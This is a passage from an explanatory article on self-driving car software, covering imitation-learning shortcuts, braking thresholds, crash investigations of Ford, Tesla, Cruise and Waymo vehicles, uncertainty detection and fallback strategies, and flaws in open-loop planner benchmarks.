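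The same caution can make a model look skilled, because most recorded driving is straight and a model that rarely turns can still have a low average error. Oh and Lee used ordinary driving recordings to compare models trained with and without this kind of reasoning. Where the human driver had moved at least 30 centimetres sideways, the model trained without the reasoning did so 18% of the time, compared with 6% for the model trained with it.

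The two studies don't cover the private systems that companies put on the road, and Oh and Lee's models were small. Still, neither study gives a reason to treat a sensible explanation as evidence of a sensible path. An engineer can test whether a car slows for a cyclist by removing the cyclist from the scene and checking whether the path changes.

### What a trainer can change

The most obvious option is to collect more rare cases. This helps when the new cases separate the right rule from the shortcut, as the randomly placed coins did in CoinRun. For a car, the equivalent might be pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks at night. But somebody has to know which cases to look for, and it is hard to find enough of them. If something happens once in a million miles, all of Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would contain about 200 examples, and they would show what Waymo's software did rather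 than what a human driver would have done.

Perturbing recorded paths takes much less effort and directly teaches the car to recover from small errors. It is easiest when the network receives a simplified map of the scene, as ChauffeurNet did, because software can redraw the map from the car's new position. A network that takes in camera images needs realistic new images, and it could learn to rely on flaws in them as shortcuts. The other road users in a recording also don't react to the car's new position. This matters little if the car drifts slightly, but real road users would react if it swerved into the next lane.

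Reinforcement learning in simulation lets the network learn from the consequences of its own mistakes without hurting anyone. The trainer then has to write a reward, which brings its own problems, and needs a simulator whose traffic behaves realistically. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested a simulator that had learned from recorded traffic. It worked well when it controlled every vehicle. When they made one car follow its recorded path instead, the simulation became noticeably worse in 25% to 30% of scenarios, depending on how large a change they counted.

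In one scenario, the car stopped for a yellow light and the simulated vehicle behind it failed to react and hit it. A network trained in such a simulator and penalized for collisions could learn not to stop at yellow lights. Schofield and colleagues propose training the simulator with some vehicles outside its control, so that it learns to react to them.

Removing the input behind a shortcut does almost no harm if the trainer knows which input it is and the car can drive without it. A car doesn't need to see its own brake light, but it does need its speed to judge its stopping distance. One compromise is to hide such an input in only some of the training examples, as ChauffeurNet did with past motion, so that the network can still use it but also has to learn to drive without it. Even removing the speed input entirely may not work, because a network that receives consecutive camera images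 can infer speed from them.

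## Turning what is sensed into braking and steering

A self-driving car follows its planned path using brakes and a steering motor, and neither does exactly what the software commands. A wet road lengthens the braking distance, and a side wind pushes the car off its path. The car uses feedback control to correct these errors, which means it acts, measures the result and corrects any difference from the plan.

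Late measurements can turn those corrections into new errors. Suppose a controller adjusts a car's position in its lane every half second, using a measurement that is half a second old:

next offset = current offset − K × previous offset

The offset is the distance from the centre of the lane, and K is the share of the measured error that the controller tries to remove. Suppose the car has been 40 centimetres too far right for a while. With K = 1, the first correction puts it in the centre. The second still uses the old measurement, so the car ends up 40 centimetres too far left and then keeps swinging from side to side. With K = 0.25, it gets within 5 centimetres of the centre in 2.5 seconds and never crosses it. Smaller corrections are less likely to overshoot when measurements are delayed, but they take longer to move the car out of danger.

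Feedback cannot correct an error in the measurement. If the software places the centre of the lane 30 centimetres too far left, a good controller will hold the car 30 centimetres left of the true centre. If a measurement is missing, the software has to substitute an assumption chosen by its designers.

### How long to wait before braking

Suppose the software decides ten times a second whether to brake hard, and each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a false alarm. An hour contains 36,000 decisions, so the car would brake hard for nothing 3.6 times an hour on average, which neither its passengers nor the drivers behind it would tolerate.

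One solution is to brake only after three readings in a row agree. This adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres. If the errors were independent, the probability of three false readings in a row would be one in a trillion, and the car would brake needlessly about once in 28 million hours.

Successive errors are rarely independent, though. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame usually still does a tenth of a second later. Suppose that 90% of false readings are followed by another. The 3.6 false readings an hour then come in runs of ten on average, so a car that brakes at the first reading of a run has a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. Because 81% of those runs (0.9 × 0.9) last at least three readings, waiting for three only lengthens the interval to about 3.4 hours.

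The wait can also be much longer than 0.2 seconds, because the software may detect a real obstacle in some frames and miss it in others. If it has an independent 80% chance of detecting the obstacle in each frame, it needs 4.8 frames on average to get three detections in a row, compared with 1.25 to get one. If the chance is 50%, it needs 14 frames instead of two. The 12 extra frames take 1.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 24 metres.

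Agreement between different kinds of sensor is more useful, since a shadow that confuses a camera has no effect on radar. But if both have to agree, the car will miss anything that either one misses. If each has an independent 50% chance of detecting a stopped car at night, they both detect it only 25% of the time. Uber's one-second delay before the Tempe crash was a cruder way to avoid reacting to false detections.

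### Ford's cruise control and stationary cars

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it ran into stationary cars at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how Ford had dealt with false alarms.

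Ford designed the adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow down for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told investigators that signs, overpasses and bridge supports can look like stopped vehicles, and that braking suddenly for them would endanger the traffic behind. Telling them apart is hard at such speeds. At 75 mph, a car that takes half a second to start braking at 7 m/s² needs about 97 metres to stop, so it has to identify the obstacle from at least that far away.

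The cars also had automatic emergency braking, which could in principle respond to stationary vehicles at any speed above 3 mph. But it needed high confidence from the radar and camera together. Ford said it did not expect current systems of this kind to reach that level when approaching a stationary car at high speed at night.

Yet Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, the car could steer itself, but its cruise control was designed not to respond to stopped vehicles, and its emergency brake was unlikely to respond to them at night. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

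On 24 February 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford crashed into a Honda that had stopped in its lane. The car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the Honda moments earlier. Nobody can tell whether the Ford's sensors detected the Honda, because the module that should have stored this information recorded nothing about the crash. The emergency braking system was switched on but did not command any braking, and the cruise control held the car at about 75 mph.

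The system also mismeasured the driver's attention. It warned drivers after they looked away from the road for five seconds, but a glance back of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. In the five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked ahead for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The software recorded him as attentive and gave no warning. At that speed, the car covers 167 metres in five seconds, which is much further than it needs to stop.

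The Philadelphia crash, on 3 March 2024, had more causes. The driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using her phone, and was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB found that if she had been driving at the speed limit, the car's safety systems would have been more likely to warn her sooner or reduce the impact. It named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. In San Antonio, it listed the automation's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing cause. In Philadelphia, it criticised Ford for allowing the automation to run so far above the speed limit.

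The NTSB issued these final findings in a report on 31 March 2026 and sent its recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation in a letter on 14 April (NTSB, 2026). WardsAuto noted that NHTSA's defects office had also opened an investigation. Ford responded that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to the television station KTVZ. That may well be true, but a cruise control can work as designed and still drive into a stopped car if it was specified to ignore stopped cars.

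### Speeding up towards a barrier in Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot accelerated into the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash from the car's stored data.

The Tesla was following another car at about 65 mph, one lane to the right of a left-hand exit. A gore, the paved triangle between two diverging lanes, separated its lane from the exit lane. White lines marked both sides of the gore, which widened to about 5 metres where the barrier began. The line between the gore and the Tesla's lane had faded.

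The Tesla steered left into the gore 5.9 seconds before impact, 171 metres from the barrier. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost the lane lines, or had found a stronger line on the left. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, which draws on the NTSB's findings, adds that the software detected a line on the right with high confidence about 3.5 seconds before impact. It was then tracking both edges of the gore, with the car near the middle. The steering controller was working well, but it was centring the car in the gore, which isn't a lane.

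The software stopped detecting a car ahead 3.9 seconds before impact. The driver had set the cruise control to 75 mph, so the Tesla accelerated from 62 mph and hit the barrier at 71 mph.

The car had left its lane and entered the gore, a strip of pavement with a barrier at the end. The lane estimate did not reflect this because it treated the edges of the gore as the edges of a lane. The collision warning and emergency brake did not detect the barrier because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles. The system then commanded the car to stay in the middle and speed up.

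The acceleration is the easiest part to fault, because not detecting a vehicle ahead is weak evidence that the road is clear, especially two seconds after the car has swerved. The Tesla was 114 metres from the barrier when it began to accelerate, and it could have stopped in about 69 metres with firm braking after a half-second delay. Even holding its speed would have helped, because the increase from 62 to 71 mph gave the car about 30% more energy at impact.

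A similar crash had happened two months earlier in Culver City, California. A Tesla on Autopilot was following a car that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. The Tesla then accelerated and hit the truck at 31 mph. It warned the driver about half a second before impact, but its emergency brake did not activate.

Tesla relied on the driver to correct such errors. The car's records show that the Mountain View driver had done so on 27 February and 19 March, when Autopilot steered left in what appears to have been the same place and he steered back within two seconds. On the day of the crash, he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. On that kind of road, Autopilot waited three minutes after last detecting his hands before showing a warning, but the Tesla hit the barrier less than six seconds after it began to steer into the gore.

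The NTSB attributed the crash to both the steering error and the driver's failure to respond. It also found that he would most likely have survived if California had repaired the crash cushion in front of the barrier, which another car had crushed 11 days earlier. In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate warning for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the software detects unusual lane lines or finds neither a valid lane nor a car ahead. The NTSB could not say whether the changes would have prevented the crash.

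### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

The main technical account is by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version with California's utilities regulator, along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company dealt with officials. Exponent depended on Cruise for its data, but its main findings are unflattering to the company. The table gives Exponent's timeline, measured from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

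| Seconds | On the road | In the Cruise car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 22 mph | Tracks both, but predicts that neither will enter the car's path |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | Tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car is travelling at 19.1 mph | Detects something in the way and starts to brake and steer right |
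| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Detects a collision, but places it on the car's side |
| 1.78 | The car stops | Does not accept this as a place to stay |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again, dragging her | Carries out a pullover |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's movement | Records a traction control event |
| 5.8 | The car is still moving | Finds a mismatch in wheel speeds and orders an immediate stop |
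| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | |

Before the first impact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner only checked whether either path would conflict with the self-driving car's own. It could not represent the possibility of one road user knocking another into the car's lane, and the self-driving car sped up slightly over the next two and a half seconds.

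Exponent calculated that the car could still have avoided her if it had sent a braking command as she landed, 6.55 metres ahead. Firm braking from 18.4 mph takes about 4.8 metres, which left only 0.2 seconds before the car had to be braking firmly. A rule requiring three agreeing readings would have used all of that time.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and a braking command 0.78 seconds before the second impact would have been early enough to prevent it. The software therefore had about two seconds to react to the first crash. These are Exponent's own figures, and they are hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, since people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected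 hazard at night.

The second movement was much easier to avoid. Cruise had programmed the car to respond differently to a collision depending partly on which side of the car was hit. The software inferred the side from the object's last tracked position. Just before impact, the lidar sensors supplying this position detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified a frontal collision as a side collision, for which the programmed response was to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

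The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have had to move to pull over. But the software's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the car drove on to find an acceptable place to stop.

A person was now under the car, but the tracking data did not show this, and the software then commanded the car to pull over. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. It eventually stopped the car because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which it treated as a fault in the car.

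In the Cruise collision, an error about the position of the impact was enough to cause the pullover. Exponent found that the unstable labels made no difference, because after a collision the software responded to every object other than a vehicle as it would to a pedestrian. In Tempe, by contrast, changing labels led to bad predictions.

Cruise then delayed correcting its mistake. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel, but its representatives did not mention it. They meant to show a video of it without describing it, but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

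### Emergency brakes, impact sensors and staying put

An independent emergency brake can stop a car when the main software makes a mistake. It needs to be independent in what it looks for as well as in its code. The Tesla and both Fords had emergency brakes, but Tesla's was not designed to detect barriers, and Ford's needed more certainty than it was likely to get at night. Ford also let drivers use BlueCruise with the emergency brake switched off. The NTSB asked Ford to require the brake to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use in new vehicles. That seems sensible, although it would not have helped in San Antonio, where the brake was already on.

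More sensitive automatic braking creates a hazard for the traffic behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 metres apart, and can both brake at 7 m/s². If the first brakes to a stop for a false alarm and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car would need a gap of 45 metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the first. If the first car instead releases its brakes after one second, the gap has shrunk by only 7 metres when the second driver reacts. Designers can therefore let the car brake on weaker evidence if it keeps checking and cancels false alarms quickly.

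A car should also need stronger evidence to speed up than to slow down. At Mountain View, a car that held its speed until it had confirmed a clear path would have had more time to detect the barrier and would have hit it less hard. Such a car would sometimes be slow to regain speed, which would annoy the drivers behind it but rarely endanger them.

Impact sensors can register contact with a person whom cameras and lidar no longer detect. They cannot prevent the first impact, and small impacts are hard to distinguish from ordinary driving. If a 1,700-kilogram car travelling at 8.3 m/s hits a 70-kilogram person and carries them along, it slows by only about 0.3 m/s. Firm braking slows it by the same amount in a twentieth of a second. A threshold low enough to detect such an impact reliably might also respond to potholes and debris, and a car that stops in a fast lane after every bump will eventually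 cause a crash.

In San Francisco, Cruise's software detected the impact but relied on faulty tracking data to locate it. Pressure sensors along the bumper could have measured the location independently. Sensors or cameras under the car might also have detected the pedestrian after the wheels passed over her.

A simpler rule would have worked without either: after hitting anything that might be a person, the car should stay stopped until someone has checked. Cruise adopted a similar rule in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to collisions. It told NHTSA that the car would have remained stationary with the new software.

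A stopped car is a hazard because it blocks the road. It may be on a railway crossing, in the way of an ambulance, or in a fast lane at night, where a car like the Fords might hit it. This is presumably why Cruise wanted its cars to pull over. But on a city street where traffic moves at 20 mph, staying put for a few minutes is usually much less dangerous than driving over someone.

The rule therefore needs an exception for places where stopping is especially dangerous, and the exception should depend on evidence that nobody is under the car. Cruise's software first detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before the car hit her. If a car has just registered a collision and can no longer detect a person it was tracking nearby, it should assume that the person may be underneath. This would sometimes strand a car when the pedestrian had only walked behind a van, but collisions are rare, so the fleet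 operator could send someone to look each time.

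## Recognising unfamiliar conditions while driving

A car can slow down, stop or ask for help in unfamiliar conditions only if its software detects that they are unfamiliar. Neural networks don't do this by default. A planning network outputs a path for any image it receives, even one of a flooded road or one obscured by glare, without indicating that the path may be unreliable.

### Scores for unfamiliarity

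The simplest checks test the sensors. Software can measure how sharp a camera image is, how many pixels the sun has saturated, or how many lidar pulses come back. It can also compare sensors that cover the same area. If radar detects a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera finds nothing there, one of them is probably wrong. Such checks can catch a dirty lens, but they can miss a situation that is new to the planner if the sensors record it clearly.

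An input-novelty score measures how far the current scene lies from the training data. Engineers often calculate it from a network's internal features instead of raw pixels. If each feature x had an average m and a typical spread s in training, a simple score is

score = ((x₁ − m₁)/s₁)² + … + ((xₙ − mₙ)/sₙ)²

With two features, a scene one spread from the average on both features gets a score of 2, and a scene five spreads away on both gets a score of 50. But unusual scenes are often harmless. A bright pink bus may get a high score and need no special response. A pedestrian crossing mid-block may get a low score because the road, the person and the street lights are each ordinary on their own.

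Another method is to train a second network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. The network should rebuild familiar scenes well and strange ones badly, so a large error suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. This check can fail in fog, because a smooth grey image is easy to rebuild.

Software can also compare its predictions with what the sensors measure a moment later. In Tempe, Elaine Herzberg kept crossing the road while Uber's software predicted that she would not, so a monitor that added up the differences could have raised an alarm without identifying what she was. However, such a monitor can't raise an alarm until a prediction has failed.

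Every score needs a threshold, which is hard to set for rare events. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those scenes along with 1% of ordinary ones. In a million scenes it raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. A car can slow slightly in response to an alarm, but it can't stop in the road every time.

### Robust imitative planning

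Another way to measure how unfamiliar conditions are is to train several networks on the same task and see how much their outputs differ. Where the recordings don't determine the right action, the networks may produce different ones. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) used this idea to build a planner they called robust imitative planning.

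They start with recordings of an expert driver and train each network on a different random sample of them. Each network learns to estimate how likely the expert would be to drive a given path in the current scene. It multiplies the likelihoods of the successive positions s along the path:

q(path) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

The planner uses the logarithm of q as the path's score. It scores each candidate path under all K networks, keeps only the lowest score, and chooses the path whose lowest score is highest:

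chosen path = the path with the greatest min(log q₁, log q₂, …, log q_K)

A further term favours paths that end near the destination. In an invented example, a car that drives on the right and has never met a roundabout arrives at one:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 |
| Left, against the traffic | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 |
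| Right, around the island | −3 | −3 | −4 | −4 |

A car that followed network 1 alone would drive over the island, and one that followed network 2 alone would turn into oncoming traffic. The planner chooses the right-hand path because no network rates it as very unlikely, even though only network 3 ranks it first.

The planner measures disagreement as the variance of a path's scores across the networks. The variance is about 0.2 for the right-hand path and 12.7 for driving over the island. If even the chosen path's variance is above a set threshold, an adaptive version of the planner asks an expert, follows the expert's path and learns from it. In the example, the car would go right without asking.

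Filos and colleagues trained their planners in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested them on features the town lacked. The pessimistic planner completed 42% of roundabout trials without an infraction, compared with 20% for a similar planner that used a single network. The figures were 87% and 74% on oddly angled turns, and 88% and 70% on hills. Averaging the networks' scores worked better on hills, at 97.5%, so the most pessimistic method wasn't always the best. The roundabout figures come from only five routes, each driven ten times.

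For each method, the researchers also looked at the uncertainty four seconds before 50 crashes. Disagreement among the networks was a useful warning, but a single network's estimate of how likely its own path was was not. When the planner could ask an expert for help, its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations it received. The expert in these tests was CARLA's own autopilot, which is always available.

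Driving models have improved greatly since 2020, so these success rates are a poor guide to current cars. The method's main weakness remains, because it comes from the training data.

### Networks that agree on a wrong answer

Suppose a car's true braking distance at v m/s is v²/14 metres. Three models learn it from recordings made at 8, 10 and 12 m/s, which show distances of 4.6, 7.1 and 10.3 metres. Each model fits a straight line through a different pair of these points. At 11 m/s, all three are within 25 centimetres of the true distance. At 30 m/s, they predict 33, 36 and 39 metres, but the car needs 64, so the predictions are within 6 metres of one another even though all of them are at least 25 metres too short.

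All three assume that distance grows in a straight line, and the recordings contain little evidence against this. Driving networks can share a flaw in the same way. If causal confusion has led them all to brake only at crosswalks, their scores will agree even when a woman crosses elsewhere.

Adding more networks therefore helps less than it appears to. If three networks are each wrong in 10% of unfamiliar scenes and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.1% of them. If they share a gap that affects 8% of those scenes, all three are wrong together in at least 8%, and more networks trained on the same recordings would probably share the gap too. A check that uses different data or a different sensor is more likely to disagree with the networks when they are wrong.

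### Slowing down for a flood

A car may detect a hazard correctly and still respond badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told NHTSA that the car detected water it might be unable to cross but drove on at reduced speed. The flood washed the car into a creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

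Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow but not stop for such a lane. The company left the form's cause field blank, so we don't know why the software kept driving.

Slowing is often a good response to uncertainty. It gives the sensors more time, and it makes a collision less severe if what looked like a plastic bag turns out to be a brick. But slowing doesn't protect a car that drives into deep water. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the water on a flooded road is too deep, and the penalties are 1,000 points for losing the car, 20 for stopping and 2 for slowing. If slowing does nothing to reduce the loss, driving on slowly has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 1,000 + 2 = 102 points, more than the 20 for stopping, so the car should stop. A planner that treated the flood like a solid obstacle, and assumed that slowing would prevent 90% of the harm, would calculate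 an expected penalty of 0.1 × 100 + 2 = 12 points and drive in.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), an acknowledgement of the recall dated 11 May, lists the final remedy as still under development and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report. NHTSA records that Waymo similarly restricted freeway driving as an interim remedy for cars that entered closed freeway lanes.

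These restrictions depend on somebody foreseeing the flood. On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reported that an empty Waymo car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's other triggers took effect.

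Another car, carrying a video journalist from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, got stuck three times, and her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, according to the newspaper's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that she told a local station the car hit one pool of water without slowing as much as she had expected. Waymo said that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were delayed.

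Waymo then paused service in Atlanta and five other cities because of the storms, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. Keeping cars away from likely floods reduces how often they encounter deep water, but a car still has to stop for water it has detected.

### Why Waymo's cars stalled in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. One possible explanation is that the software couldn't handle unlit signals.

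Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives a different explanation. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car may first request confirmation that its choice is safe. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed responses, which added to the congestion in some cases. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

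Waymo doesn't say how many cars stalled or for how long. It also doesn't mention mobile networks, although Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had disabled some. Poor connections may have contributed. Waymo's explanation is still plausible, because a backlog can form easily.

Suppose a fleet has 600 cars, and its remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car normally sends one request every two hours, the staff receive only 5 requests a minute. In a power cut, each car might need help after every 10 minutes of driving. The fleet would then send 60 requests a minute if no car had to wait, so a queue grows until the time cars spend waiting cuts the rate to 40. Each car then gets an answer every 600/40 = 15 minutes on average, and it spends 10 of those minutes driving and 5 waiting, so 200 cars are stopped at any moment.

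Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to free particular cars first. That could be difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

As the power cut continued, Waymo paused its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to depots in waves. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, if each car sent half as many requests, the fleet would send 30 a minute and the queue would almost disappear.

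### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Poor visibility is a harder problem because it weakens the evidence the car would use to detect it. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a vehicle ahead, and the software would detect it 99% of the time in clear air but only 40% of the time in strong glare. If the software detects nothing in clear air, the chance that a vehicle is there falls to 1%. In glare, it is still

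0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 38%

A car that doesn't know its cameras are dazzled will treat a 38% risk as a 1% risk.

When Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras were degraded. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into whether that software works and warns drivers properly. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

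In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the conditions that impaired its view or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA thinks there may be others, because gaps in Tesla's data made such crashes hard to identify.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Tesla has also said that a newer way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

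The agency then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles according to its opening document (NHTSA, 2026). In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026). The agency wants to know how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view and then to warn the driver. It also asked for the thresholds of two trained detectors, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and for their numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. Outsiders can't judge how well either detector works without those numbers.

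NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A silent yellow alert might annoy drivers less, especially if many of the alerts were false, but a driver who isn't watching the screen could easily miss it.

The investigation had not led to a recall by August 2026. That month, the agency gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those on the individual crashes, the driver alerts and Tesla's efforts to reduce false alarms, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

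Detecting unfamiliar conditions helps only if the car then responds suitably. In fog, a car could limit its speed so that it can always stop within the distance it can see. If it can see 50 metres, starts braking after half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², the limit is about 23 m/s (52 mph). If it relies on a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to notice a warning and start braking, the limit falls to about 14 m/s (32 mph).

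### Choosing a fallback

A driverless car that shouldn't continue can stop where it is, pull over or ask for help. Its operator can also keep it away from hazards.

| Fallback | When it is suitable | Problem when many cars need it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Moving may hurt someone, and traffic is slow enough to stop behind the car | Stopped cars block junctions, ambulances and one another |
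| Pull over | The car can still sense and steer reliably, and has a clear space | Kerb space runs out |
| Ask remote assistance | The car can wait safely for an answer | Requests queue up, and the network may fail |
| Do not drive there | The operator can foresee the hazard | Whole cities lose service, and cars already out need somewhere to go |

Stopping in the lane is the simplest fallback for the software to carry out, but it is dangerous on a fast road. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the software had stopped the cars as a fallback. On city streets, the main problem is congestion. If a lane carries 600 cars an hour and a stopped car blocks it for 5 minutes, 50 cars collect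 behind it. At 7 metres each, they fill 350 metres of road, enough to block several junctions.

Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to steer to a safe place using the same sensors and software that may have just failed. The Cruise car pulled over this way with a pedestrian underneath it. Pulling over makes more sense when the sensors and software still work well and the problem is outside the car, such as a dark traffic signal. If 100 cars in a fleet pull over at the same time, they need at least 700 metres of free kerb.

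Remote assistance is good for questions of judgement, such as whether a police officer is waving the car through. It is too slow for emergencies, because even a quick answer might take ten seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 200 metres. The answer can also be wrong, as it was when a Waymo agent misidentified the school bus in Austin. A car that loses its connection also needs a safe way to act without an answer. Axios raised the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire, which could easily cut both power and mobile service.

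Staying away is usually the safest choice if the warning comes early enough. An operator can also withdraw only part of its fleet. In the power-cut example, 350 cars would send at most 35 requests a minute, which the staff could keep up with. The operator would have to park the other 250 before a queue built up, so it would need to recognise the power cut within minutes. A single car can't recognise a power cut, since one dark signal may just be a broken light. But if ten cars on different streets report dark signals in the same minute, the operator has strong evidence of one.

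## Testing before release

Developers look for these faults before release in roughly four stages. The early stages are inexpensive and safe, and the later ones are slower and more realistic. Developers first run the software on recorded drives, which can expose a gap in what the software represents. With recordings of people crossing away from crosswalks, Uber's engineers would probably have seen that the labels kept changing and the predicted paths pointed the wrong way. But the car in a recording goes where its human driver took it, regardless of what the software would have done.

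In simulation, the software's choices change what happens next, so engineers can see whether a late prediction ends in a crash. They can also test a child running into the road a thousand times without hurting anyone, but only if the simulator includes children. On a closed track, the software must handle real tyres, brakes and glare, which can expose a wrong assumption about stopping distance or visibility. Each scene takes time to stage, so a track team can test few of them.

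The last stage is supervised driving on public roads, the only stage in which the car encounters situations that nobody planned. These situations reveal a gap in the specification only if someone compares them with what the software assumes. Uber failed to make this comparison when its operators repeatedly encountered people crossing mid-block.

### Good scores without looking at the road

An open-loop test compares the software's plan with a recording of human driving, without carrying the plan out. Researchers long ranked planners on the nuScenes dataset by the average distance between the planned path and the human's.

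Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a planner with no cameras or lidar. Its input was 21 numbers describing the car's recent path, its speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. Its planned paths were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD-Base, a leading planner that uses cameras. Its paths had slightly more predicted collisions, but the difference was only two or three samples out of 4,819. The command also revealed part of the human's path, since "left" meant that the driver would move more than 2 metres left within three seconds.

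In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the car's recent path from the inputs and still got a planning error of 0.35 metres. When they fed blank images to the driving model VAD, it stopped detecting objects, but its planned paths barely changed. This was largely because the nuScenes dataset is mostly straight driving.

Li and colleagues then measured how often a planned path hit the kerb. The planner without cameras did so in 2.9% of cases, compared with 1.6% for a version of UniAD, a camera-based planner that had scored worse on distance. The usual scores left out the edge of the road, just as a bad objective leaves out something that matters.

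### When the two kinds of test disagree

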